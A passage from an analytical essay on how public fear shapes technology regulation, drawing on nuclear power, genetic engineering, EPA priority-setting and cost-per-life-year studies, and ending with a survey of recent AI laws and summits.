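Estimates for longer periods need bolder assumptions. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) calculate that 2.3 million premature deaths could have been avoided if nuclear power had displaced fossil fuels, and treat the Three Mile Island accident as the turning point that prevented this. But the goal of 1,000 American reactors by 2000 was already unrealistic by 1979, since utilities had stopped ordering them. Lang (2017) estimates that reactors might now cost a tenth of what they do if costs had kept falling until 2015 as they did in the early years. He dates the reversal to the late 1960s, a decade before the accident. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs in the United States more than doubled each time total capacity doubled, and that the first plant of a standard design was usually the cheapest.

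All these estimates leave out the accidents that strict regulation prevented. Nobody can count those, so the harm from caution is easier to measure than the benefit. The German study is still strong evidence that a government responding to public dread can replace a dramatic hazard with an undramatic one that kills more people.

### Losing trust and regaining it

Slovic came to think that the nuclear industry's real problem was public distrust rather than ignorance. He argues that people lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. For example, one act of embezzlement convinces people that their accountant is a thief, and however many honest days follow, they do little to change people's minds.

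He tested this in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993). He asked 103 college students how much each of 45 imaginary news items about the managers of a large nuclear plant near their homes would raise or lower their trust. Bad news, such as falsified safety records, had much stronger effects than good news, such as a year without safety problems. The only good news with a substantial effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant.

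Part of this asymmetry is good reasoning. Suppose a safe plant has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year and an unsafe plant has a one in 100 chance. A year without a serious accident is almost equally likely at both plants (99.99 against 99 per cent), so it is weak evidence of safety, but an accident is 100 times more likely at the unsafe plant, so it is strong evidence of danger. The students' items also weren't matched in size. A cover-up is a bigger event than a quiet year, and a fairer test would compare it with something equally striking, such as managers closing a profitable plant to fix a fault they found themselves. The citizens' board did work because it gave people power over the plant and didn't ask them to take anyone's word.

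Slovic's theory also does not predict that a loss of support for a technology will be permanent. After Three Mile Island, support regained about half of what it had lost within nine months, despite widespread belief that the company had hidden the danger. In Gallup's polls, American support for nuclear energy fell to 44 per cent in 2016. The Manhattan Institute's *Is There a Future for Nuclear Power in the United States?* reports that 49 per cent were in favour and 49 per cent against in 2019. By March 2025, 61 per cent were in favour.

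In 1994 Slovic expected people to tolerate nuclear power more if they came to see a greater need for it, and that may be what happened. Worries about climate change and energy prices have given people reasons to want it, and there has been no accident on the scale of Fukushima since 2011. Its newest supporters are technology companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a series of agreements since 2024 between the nuclear industry and companies that need constant power for AI data centres. One of them would restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019, when cheap natural gas and flat demand were pushing many American reactors into retirement (Physics Today, *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?*). These deals are evidence of demand for electricity, not of public trust, and polls can't measure how much of the new support would survive another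 accident.

### What carries over to AI

The nuclear record supports a few fairly specific lessons about handling fear. An official who presents an uncertain estimate as settled may have to withdraw it, which then becomes evidence that officials can't be trusted. Comparing an imposed risk with a voluntary one doesn't address what worries people. Slovic advised that public relations would not create trust, but that competent and aggressive regulation, public involvement and control, and a trouble-free record might. Jim Prosser, whom Gruber (2026) quotes at length, agrees that accidents, not bad communication, ended the growth of nuclear power. But he argues that two decades of talking over people's heads had left the industry with no public trust when the accidents came, and that AI executives who answer worries about jobs and homework with talk of civilisation are repeating the mistake.

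Just Security draws a different lesson from the same history, warning that a single large AI disaster could turn the public against the technology and bring heavy regulation. It argues that moderate oversight now would therefore protect the industry as well as everyone else. The advice may be sound, but Three Mile Island is weak support for the premise, because utilities had already stopped ordering reactors before the accident, whereas AI companies have had no shortage of customers. Reactors were also more vulnerable to public opposition than chatbots are, because they needed sites, permits and a decade of borrowing, and lawsuits that delayed construction added interest. Data centres are the part of AI that most resembles reactors, and local opposition has had the most effect there.

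The comparison holds better for how people learn about danger. Frightening fiction about both technologies appeared before either had a serious accident, and insiders in both fields left their jobs and issued warnings. In the 1970s three nuclear engineers left General Electric and joined groups that opposed nuclear power, much as safety researchers have left AI companies. In both cases, experts had to estimate the odds of a catastrophe that had never happened. Nuclear engineers could base their estimates partly on how often components such as pumps failed, but there are no comparable failure rates for AI.

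*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern weapons, treaties and inspections, while a smaller and newer group looks at the safety of power plants. The works describe similarities in the scale of possible harm, the mixture of civilian and military uses, and the race between great powers. They also list differences: AI is software that spreads easily, private companies lead its development, it changes faster than institutions can, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is instructive. But some of the researchers she reviews warn that nuclear history is a single case, so it can't show which of its features mattered.

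Hiroshima has the largest effect on how people feel about nuclear power. Slovic thinks the bomb is why frightening images of nuclear energy overwhelmed the hopeful ones, which had been just as grand in the 1920s. AI has had no such event, and many people use it daily and like it, whereas reactors offered most people no visible benefit. Opinion about AI should therefore be more divided and easier to change in either direction.

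The German estimate also has no equivalent for AI. Economists could estimate the cost of avoiding reactors because they knew roughly what replaced them and how many people coal smoke kills. Nobody has comparable figures for the medicines that a slower AI industry would delay, or for the people harmed by biased software while a government prepares for catastrophe.

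## Biotechnology as a test case

Genetic engineering has caused two large public disputes. In the 1970s Americans argued about whether scientists could safely splice genes in laboratories, but the argument was mostly over within a few years. In the 1990s Europeans began to argue about food from genetically modified (GM) crops, and they still do. By 1985 Slovic and colleagues had placed DNA technology on their map of hazards, where it ranked high on unknown risk, like nuclear power, and moderately high on dread. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, take this as a sign that the technology could have worried people before it became controversial. But one position on the map can't explain why the first dispute faded and the second lasted, so something other than dread and novelty must have mattered.

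### The laboratory dispute: Asilomar and Cambridge

In 1974 a committee of biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some gene-splicing experiments until they had met to discuss the dangers. One fear was that a gut bacterium carrying a gene from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 at a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). The participants wrote in their *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) that nobody had yet put the technique to practical use, but they expected somebody would.

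They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines, released on 23 June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how well they contained organisms.

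On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on Harvard University's plan to build a laboratory for this research. In MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a recording of the hearings, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, tells Harvard's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room didn't know their abbreviations. *Current Opinion*, from the left-wing scientists' magazine *Science for the People*, reports that two hearings drew overflow crowds. At the second, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. It also appointed a board of residents, including a doctor, a former councillor and a public health nurse, to review the research.

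According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 it decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February the council, including Vellucci, voted unanimously to make almost all of the board's recommendations law. According to the National Library of Medicine, the new rules required safety training for laboratory workers and required the committees overseeing the research to include laboratory technicians as well as scientists. Cambridge Day (2026) calls this the country's first local ordinance on genetic experiments and says the debate led to the biotechnology boom in the city's Kendall Square. The two leading universities nearby probably had more to do with the boom, but the rules clearly didn't drive the industry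 away.

Several developments calmed the wider concern, but they happened too close together for anyone to separate their effects. Researchers found that the weakened laboratory bacteria did not settle in the human gut, and nobody fell ill from an engineered organism. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In 1982 insulin made by engineered bacteria went on sale, so people with diabetes could see a benefit.

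The Cambridge verdict came before all of these except some of the laboratory evidence, so it is the best sign that the process itself mattered. Within seven months, a council that had split 5–4 agreed unanimously. The residents on the board had real power because they could have recommended a ban, like the citizens' board that could close a nuclear plant, which was the only good news that substantially raised trust among the students Slovic surveyed. But this was one city, and nobody polled its residents before and after.

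Critics of Asilomar say that the organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons, the genetic modification of human beings, and who would own and profit from the technology. Most of the people who made the rules also wanted to do the research. Defenders reply that a four-day meeting could deal only with the urgent problem, and that the scientists handled it well because they raised the alarm before any accident and loosened the rules as evidence came in. But ownership and profit were among the issues Europeans raised about GM food twenty years later.

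### Why Europe and the United States diverged

The European dispute over GM food didn't start with dread of new food. *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for the British Parliament, describes fairly favourable press coverage and public support for biotechnology in Britain from 1973 to 1996. Shoppers responded fairly well to cheese made with an enzyme from modified yeast, which went on sale in the early 1990s, and to GM tomato paste, which two supermarket chains introduced in 1995 and 1996. This fits poorly with the idea that people fear what is new, because GM food caused the least controversy when it was newest.

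In March 1996 the British health secretary announced that a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, had probably come from beef infected with BSE, or mad cow disease. Ministers had told the public for years that beef was safe. In the same year, Europe began to import American soya and maize in shipments that mixed GM and ordinary crops. Shoppers had been able to choose whether to buy the GM tomato paste, but food companies could no longer tell them which products contained GM ingredients.

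Durant and Lindsey counted how often newspaper articles on GM food also mentioned BSE. About 25 per cent did in January 1999, and 13 per cent did from January to June as a whole. They conclude that BSE helped to start the controversy. The count shows that journalists connected the two subjects, but not that BSE changed what readers thought.

The dispute peaked in Britain in February 1999. In August 1998 a food scientist, Arpad Pusztai, had said on television that GM potatoes damaged the immune systems of rats. His institute suspended him for announcing the results before peer review. On 12 February the *Guardian* published a letter from scientists who supported him, and GM food led the national press, television and radio news for eight to ten days. The *Daily Mirror* called the prime minister, Tony Blair, "The Prime Monster" for saying he ate "Frankenstein Food". Most food companies then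 stopped using GM ingredients, and the government reorganised its regulators. Durant and Lindsey judge that public opinion moved from cautious approval in 1996 to sceptical disapproval by late 1999.

Several European governments began blocking new GM approvals in 1998, in what was called a "de facto" moratorium because no law had established it. *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the European Parliament prepared to end the moratorium in 2001 by approving a stricter directive. Approvals did not resume until 2004, after the EU had also passed new rules on labelling and tracing GM food.

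American farmers, meanwhile, were growing over half of the country's soya and more than 70 per cent of its cotton from GM seed. The US government had decided in the 1980s to regulate the technology under existing laws, so there was no new bill to debate. *The Politics of Genetically Engineered Foods*, from IATP, an American think tank critical of GM crops, cites a poll in which 62 per cent of Americans did not know that such food was already on sale.

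Better knowledge doesn't explain why Americans were calmer about GM food. The American economist Jayson Lusk surveyed consumers in the United States, England and France and tested their knowledge of GM food with true-or-false questions. ConfectioneryNews' *Europe concerned about GM biscuits* (2003) reports that the French were confident they knew a lot, but the three groups' knowledge hardly differed. The French and English were more concerned about the environment than the Americans and less hopeful that technology would improve society. Gaskell and colleagues report that 69 per cent of Americans thought GM food useful, compared with 46 per cent of Europeans.

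Americans may also have been calm partly because they paid little attention to GM food. The Pew Research Center (2015) found that 57 per cent of Americans considered GM food generally unsafe to eat and 37 per cent considered it safe. Among members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 88 per cent considered it safe. This 51-point gap between the public and scientists was the largest on any of the 13 scientific issues that Pew compared. By then Americans had been eating GM ingredients for almost two decades. The distrust that Europeans acted on in 1999 was common in the United States too, but it had much less effect on what farmers planted or shops sold, just as widespread worry about AI has had little effect on what voters rank as important.

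### Was the public simply ignorant?

Many scientists and officials thought that people opposed GM food because they misunderstood it, and there is some evidence for this. Gaskell and colleagues analysed the 1999 Eurobarometer, a survey of 17 European countries that included a ten-question biology quiz. One of the quiz's false statements was that GM tomatoes contain genes while ordinary tomatoes do not. Among people who thought GM food risky, each correct answer lowered the odds of seeing no benefit in it by about 10 per cent.

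Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001), in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, tested whether ignorance explained public concern about agricultural biotechnology. They held 55 focus group sessions in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain in 1998 and 1999, and separately studied what officials, companies and campaigners believed about the public. The focus group participants knew little about genetics, but few of their worries came from mistaken beliefs about it. They asked why anyone needed GM food, who would benefit, who had decided to develop it, whether regulators were strong enough to stand up to large companies, and who would be responsible for any unexpected harm.

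None of these questions has an answer in a genetics textbook, so participants relied on other knowledge. They knew that bees fly from field to field and, from their own jobs, that workers don't always follow the rules. Most of all, they remembered how institutions had behaved before. Officials tended to blame BSE for a sudden collapse in trust, but participants saw the way it was handled as typical of such institutions. They didn't demand zero risk. They assumed that science couldn't foresee everything and distrusted authorities who denied this.

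Focus groups can't show how common a view is, and Marris and colleagues followed the same plan in every session, which may have made the groups sound more alike. But Gaskell and colleagues held discussions in ten countries and heard similar doubts, especially about what purpose GM food served when the shops were already full.

Gaskell and colleagues then checked this against the survey. They divided respondents by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed risks to future generations. The last column shows how many in each group thought society should encourage GM food.

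| Group | Share of respondents (per cent) | Would encourage GM food (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| See benefits, no risk | 14 | 81 |
| See benefits and risk | 18 | 52 |
| See no benefits, no risk | 6 | 27 |
| See risk, no benefits | 62 | 17 |

Perceived benefit made more difference to support for GM food than perceived risk did. Seeing benefits raised support by 35 points among people who saw a risk and by 54 among people who didn't. Seeing no risk raised support by 29 points among people who saw benefits and by only 10 among people who didn't. Gaskell and colleagues conclude that telling people the food is safe will do little to persuade those who see no point in it. They compare GM food with mobile phones, which people bought in growing numbers despite frequent stories about brain damage.

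The figures exclude people who answered "don't know" or chose the neutral option, so fewer than 62 per cent of all Europeans were firmly in the largest group. Gaskell and colleagues acknowledge that the affect heuristic offers another explanation. Someone who dislikes GM food may deny its benefits and assert its risks because of that dislike.

Dread and novelty still explain part of the dispute. Eighty per cent of the people in the table saw a risk, and involuntary exposure and unfairness, which troubled the focus groups, belong to the dread factor. But the early rating studies had no scale for trust, and dread can't explain why Europeans broadly accepted medicines made with the same technique. Marris and colleagues found that people preferred the medical uses partly for their benefits and partly because they expected stricter testing and better information. Even a perfect explanation of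 the science of GM crops would not have answered most of their questions.

### A public debate that misread the public

In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate, "GM Nation?", before it decided whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. More than 36,000 people filled in questionnaires, and their answers looked like overwhelming opposition. *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga et al., 2005) reports a survey that put equivalent questions to a representative sample of 1,363 people shortly afterwards. It found that the volunteers did not fully represent the public, many of whom were ambivalent.

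In the representative sample reported in Ipsos' *GM Food*, 85 per cent thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, but 45 per cent thought GM crops could benefit consumers and 56 per cent thought they could benefit people in developing countries. Seventy-nine per cent wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food. An evaluation by researchers from three British institutions reached the same conclusion about the volunteers, though FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reports that the researchers still thought the debate an important experiment. The two studies share a researcher, Tom Horlick-Jones, so they aren't independent of each other. In 2004 the government approved one GM maize with conditions, and its maker, Bayer, soon withdrew it.

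Golden Rice is the usual example of the harm such caution can do. Scientists engineered it to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, because vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. They announced it in 2000, but the Philippines did not approve it for cultivation until 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024. Supporters blame the delay on approval rules written for a feared technology and on campaigners, who destroyed a field trial in 2013. But the first version contained too little beta-carotene, and breeders later struggled to get good yields from a replacement, so opposition explains only some of the delay.

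The focus groups in Marris and colleagues' study thought helping farmers in poor countries was a worthy aim, though Europeans often hear that they opposed GM crops out of selfishness. Participants doubted it would happen, and they resented biotechnology companies for using the claim that GM crops could "feed the world" as marketing.

### What happened when Vermont required labels

The focus groups wanted labels so that they could refuse GM food, send companies a message, and trace any harm. Many scientific organisations opposed mandatory labels because shoppers might read them as warnings. Vermont, the only American state whose labelling law took effect, provided a real-world test. From 1 July 2016, packages of GM food there had to say that it was "produced" or "partially produced" with genetic engineering. A federal law overrode the requirement later that month, but the labels stayed on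 many packages.

Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, used 7,871 survey answers to compare Vermont with the rest of the country before and after the change, a method called difference-in-differences. If opinion shifts in Vermont but not elsewhere, something that happened in Vermont probably caused it. The table shows average scores from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most opposed or concerned.

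| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Average opposition in Vermont fell by 0.24 points after the labels appeared and rose by 0.04 elsewhere, a relative fall of 0.28 points. Controlling for age, politics and other traits hardly changed this. Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline figure of a 19 per cent fall comes from a model that also gives each place its own trend over time. Opposition in Vermont had been rising, so this model counts the rise that didn't continue as part of the labels' effect, which roughly doubles the estimate to 0.59 points. Without those trends, the estimated fall is about 7 per cent.

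Even that result depends on the high opposition score in March 2016, just before the labels appeared. By March 2017, opposition in both Vermont and elsewhere was almost the same as in March 2014. The labels may have calmed people, or a temporary rise may have passed. The two samples also answered different questions: Vermonters told an interviewer by phone whether they supported GM ingredients, while people elsewhere reported online how worried they were that GM food would harm their health within two weeks. Comparing the changes in each sample removes any constant difference between the questions, but not a difference in how answers to them change over time.

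The study is therefore good evidence that labels didn't frighten people and only moderate evidence that they reassured them. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give people a sense of control, which would fit the account of dread, but they didn't measure it. Lusk suggested another explanation to Brian Wallheimer of Purdue University, which is that shoppers may see the label on a brand they trust and decide the ingredients must be fine.

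### Gene-edited plants, and whether "Frankenfood" hid the duller problems

The EU has begun to loosen its rules on gene-edited plants. In 2018 its highest court ruled that plants altered by newer gene-editing methods fell under the strict rules for GM organisms. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and the Parliament and the member states adopted them on 17 June 2026. The new rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from July 2028. They cover edits at a chosen place in a plant's DNA and genes added from plants that could crossbreed with it.

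The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that could have come from conventional breeding, and they are exempt from most of the GM rules. Category 2 covers all the others, which still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and labels. Category 1 seed must be labelled, but food from these plants need not be. Shoppers will therefore lose the choice that the focus groups asked for when buying category 1 food, and if trust depended on labels, concern could return once that food reaches shops.

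AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reports that large seed companies had long wanted this approach and that campaign groups call it deregulation by the back door. GMWatch's *Review 606*, from a campaign site, links the change to Brexit and the rise of the far right, and notes that the industry has not won looser rules for older GM crops. The new law is therefore weak evidence that Europeans stopped dreading GM food, since governments may have given more weight to industry, trade and climate than they did in 1999.

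The law also bears on whether dramatic fears drew attention away from duller problems, such as herbicide resistance and seed-market concentration. Weeds evolve to survive a herbicide when farmers grow crops that tolerate it and spray it every year. Mergers have left four companies with about half of the world's commercial seed sales.

The new rules partly address both. A plant that tolerates herbicides or makes an insecticide can't enter category 1, however small the edit. Companies must declare their patents, and the Commission must study how patents affect breeders and farmers. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) adds that farmers keep the right to save and replant seed.

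The 1999 coverage doesn't fit the displacement story well either. Durant and Lindsey found that a scare about rats and potatoes grew within weeks into an argument about labelling, intensive farming, the power of multinational companies and the impartiality of ministers. Political journalists wrote more of the news stories than science journalists did. "Frankenstein food" seems to have drawn people into the subject, where they found the less dramatic issues. This is better supported for corporate power than for herbicide resistance, which Durant and Lindsey don't name among their main themes.

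The United States offers a rough comparison because its public was much less alarmed. If alarm had kept regulators from dealing with the dull problems, Americans should have dealt with them better. Instead, weeds resistant to glyphosate, the main weedkiller used on GM crops, spread widely across American farmland, and the seed industry consolidated. American farmers also planted far more GM crops, which gave resistance more chance to evolve, so the comparison can't show that European alarm did any good.

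Officials narrowed the discussion more than the public did. Before 2026, EU approval of a GM crop depended mainly on whether it was safe for health and the environment, so the procedure left little room for objections about who would own the seed. Marris and colleagues found that policymakers tended to classify such objections as "ethical" or "non-scientific", while the focus groups saw them as part of the same judgment about whether to trust the technology.

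## Whether governments' priorities follow public fear

European officials knew the public was alarmed about GM crops, but their procedures gave them little way to consider the reasons. Environmental officials in the United States seem to have followed public alarm more closely, and they documented this unusually well. Much of the worry that governments will put frightening AI risks ahead of more harmful ones is based on cases like the American one.

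### The agency that ranked its own problems

In the mid-1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked about 75 of its managers and experts to compare 31 environmental problems it might work on. Their report, *Unfinished Business*, came out in February 1987. Morgenstern (1987), who ran the agency's policy analysis office, explained in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* that four groups ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as haze and damaged materials.

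The groups had less data than they expected, so they often relied on judgement. For example, they had reasonably good figures for about 30 toxic air pollutants, which together posed a moderately high risk. They had to guess whether these 30 were the worst, because hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might also have counted.

The staff then compared their rankings with the agency's effort and with national polls. This table shows some of the problems where the rankings and the effort differed.

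| Problem | Staff ranking of the risk | EPA's effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |
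| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | Relatively high | Low | High |

Morgenstern concluded that the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the estimated risks. Chemical accidents were an exception. The public worried a great deal about them and the staff also thought the risk fairly high, but the agency made little effort to prevent them.

The study doesn't prove that the public had the wrong priorities. The staff deliberately ignored whether people choose a risk, are familiar with it or share it fairly, which are some of the factors that make people dread a hazard. They also ranked the risk that remained under existing controls. Industrial water pollution looked like a small risk partly because the agency had spent years reducing it, and cutting that work might have brought the danger back. Morgenstern accepted this point but noted that hazardous waste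 looked like a low risk even though the agency had spent little on it. The staff didn't consider how much it would cost to reduce each risk, so a high ranking didn't mean that more money would help.

The study also can't show that public fear caused the mismatch. The EPA administered nine major laws, many with detailed deadlines, and it could not drop a legal duty just because something else mattered more. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that these laws left the agency little freedom to set priorities by risk. Public fear may have shaped the laws, but the agency's campaigns against waste dumps may also have made people more afraid of the dumps.

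### How a scare becomes a law

Fear can change a law more easily when many people come to fear the same thing at about the same time. Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran call one way this happens an "availability cascade" (*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, 1999).

A cascade usually starts with a striking event. People who know little about the danger adopt the view of others who seem worried, which is reasonable when finding out for themselves would be hard. Each person who joins makes the belief look better supported, although no new evidence has appeared. Others have doubts but keep quiet so their neighbours won't think them heartless. With the doubters silent, people hear the frightening account more often, so the danger comes to mind more easily and seems more likely. Campaigners, companies or officials who understand this process can speed it up by choosing which cases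 to publicise.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls. The Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste there between 1942 and 1953, and local authorities later allowed houses and a school to be built on and around the site. After years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed in 1976, and the local press reported children with burns and black sludge. The EPA found traces of carcinogens in basements but did not consider them dangerous. Lois Gibbs, a resident, went door to door organising protests.

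In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and advised pregnant women and children under two to leave. He meant this as a precaution, but the other residents asked why their own health mattered less. The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families.

Scientists who questioned the danger had little effect. In early 1980 a study reported damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it before peer review, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Reviewers later rejected the study as flawed. Anyone who urged caution risked being accused of helping with a cover-up. Congress passed the Superfund law that year, with $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites over five years. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

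The Love Canal story fits the theory well, though Kuran and Sunstein chose it for that reason. They acknowledge that the EPA was already drafting a waste law before the scare, so Love Canal probably affected the law's timing and size more than whether it passed. They also argue that the money would have saved more lives if the government had spent it on dangers such as smoking and poor diet, but they don't show that Congress would have spent it that way.

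A cascade can also spread a true belief. Kuran and Sunstein say that such campaigns sometimes draw attention to long-neglected problems. So even if fear of AI is spreading as a cascade, a government can't conclude from that whether the fear is exaggerated.

Cascades can stay within one group, which might explain why fear that AI will end humanity has risen among American liberals but not conservatives. To check this, researchers would need to know who influenced whom, and polls don't record that.

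### Breyer's experts

Stephen Breyer, an American judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public fear and Congress reinforce each other. In his account, people overestimate a risk and Congress responds with a strict law. Scientists can't say exactly how dangerous small doses are, so the decisions of the agency enforcing the law look arbitrary. People then trust the agency less and demand even stricter rules.

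One of Breyer's examples was a waste dump in New Hampshire. An extra $9.3 million made it safe for children to eat the soil on 245 days a year instead of 70, although the site was a swamp where no children were eating soil (Zubler (1994), in a review of *Breaking the Vicious Circle*). Breyer also drew on *Reducing Risk* (1990), a follow-up to *Unfinished Business* by EPA's scientific advisers. In it, the public and the experts again disagreed about many risks.

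Breyer proposed that a small, prestigious group of civil servants with experience in several agencies coordinate health and safety rules across the government, protected from day-to-day politics. Joseph Biden, who then chaired the Senate committee that questioned Breyer, called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer answered that voters could more easily hold to account one group with published criteria than many scattered decisions.

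Zubler accepted that answer but thought Breyer underrated ordinary people, since workers judge the dangers of their jobs fairly accurately. Others doubted the experts. Pollak (1995), in *Regulating Risks*, questioned the numerical risk assessments that supply the "scientific" part of the process, and the economists Viscusi and Gayer argue that government policies also suffer from psychological and political biases. Breyer's own account supports these doubts, since the officials behind the New Hampshire clean-up were experts who pursued one goal too far.

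For AI, insulated experts would probably help most with harms that experts can measure, such as errors in medical software. Because experts disagree so widely about extinction, policy on it would largely depend on which experts were chosen.

### What a year of life costs

Some of Breyer's strongest evidence was how widely rules varied in cost per life saved. A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life, while a rule on hazardous waste disposal cost $4.2 billion. Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, had published a similar comparison of 44 regulations in 1986 and judged about half of them too expensive.

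*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) compared 587 measures by dividing the net cost of each by the years of life it saved. For example, a vaccination campaign that costs $1 million and adds a total of 50 years of life costs $20,000 per life-year. The median cost per life-year was $19,000 for medical treatment, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

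Tengs then worked with John Graham of Harvard University on 185 of the measures. According to a report she wrote for NCPA, a free-market think tank, the measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. The same money could have saved 1,230,000 years if spent on the most cost-effective measures, a difference Graham called "statistical murder".

People tend to dread poisons because they are invisible, can cause cancer, and are rarely a risk people choose. But these figures don't show that dread drove government spending, because many of the costly measures were never adopted. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling found that 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the second study never took effect (Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*). The most expensive of the 587 measures, a control on chloroform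 from paper mills at $99 billion per life-year, had not even been proposed by an agency. Regulators had often rejected the costly measures because of their cost, so there was no spending on them to redirect to better programmes.

Tengs replied that companies might have adopted some of the measures voluntarily. Heinzerling found this implausible because few firms would pay such sums unless the law required it. She had testified against Graham's appointment to run the White House office that reviews regulations, so she was not neutral, but her count relies on public records. Even on Tengs and Graham's own figures, only about 5 per cent of the possible gain in lives came from toxin control, and more than half came from medicine. Toxin control isn't always expensive, either. The White House budget office (OMB) later listed ten rules issued between 1995 and 2000, including an EPA rule for oil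 refineries that had a net cost below zero.

The comparisons also depend on value judgements. Counting years of life gives more weight to saving a child than a pensioner. Many people would agree with that, but the figures can't prove them right. The comparisons also leave out benefits other than saving lives, such as healthier rivers. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, argue that expert cost-benefit analysis conceals that regulation endorses one group's vision of society over another's. They concede that this concealment may be the best defence of such analysis, because it keeps a divisive argument out of the law, but they would rather find democratic procedures that respect different worldviews.

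### Which AI risks got attention, and which got rules

If governments treated AI risks as the EPA treated waste dumps, they would put the most effort into the most dreaded ones. Extinction got a lot of official attention. In November 2023, six months after scientists and company heads signed the statement on extinction, Britain held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The 28 countries that signed its declaration, along with the EU, warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Of the four round tables on risk, three covered topics related to existential risk and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they didn't mean to play down bias or misinformation, which they thought national governments and existing international bodies could handle better.

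In February 2024, a House of Lords committee told the British government that its focus on frontier AI safety was too narrow. The committee considered fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract ministers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks, child abuse images and the use of copyrighted work to train AI.

Binding law has followed a different pattern. The table shows some of the main measures.

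| Measure | Date | Main concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | Severe and everyday harms | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Severe harm from the most capable models | Countries signed it, but it has no legal force |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | Biased decisions about jobs, loans and housing | Legislators postponed it before it took effect |
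| EU AI Act | August 2024 | Mostly everyday harms, with some duties for the most capable models | It applies in stages |
| California's SB 1047 | August 2024 | Catastrophes involving the most capable models | The governor vetoed it |
| US Take It Down Act | May 2025 | Sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes | It became law |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Catastrophes involving the most capable models | It became law |
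| California's SB 243 | October 2025 | Companion chatbots and self-harm | It became law |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Severe harm from the most capable models | The governor signed it, to take effect in 2027 |

Laws on catastrophic AI risk require less than public discussion of it might suggest. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model. The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further, for example by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down.

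The laws on deepfakes and companion chatbots are more direct. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. SB 243 requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine.

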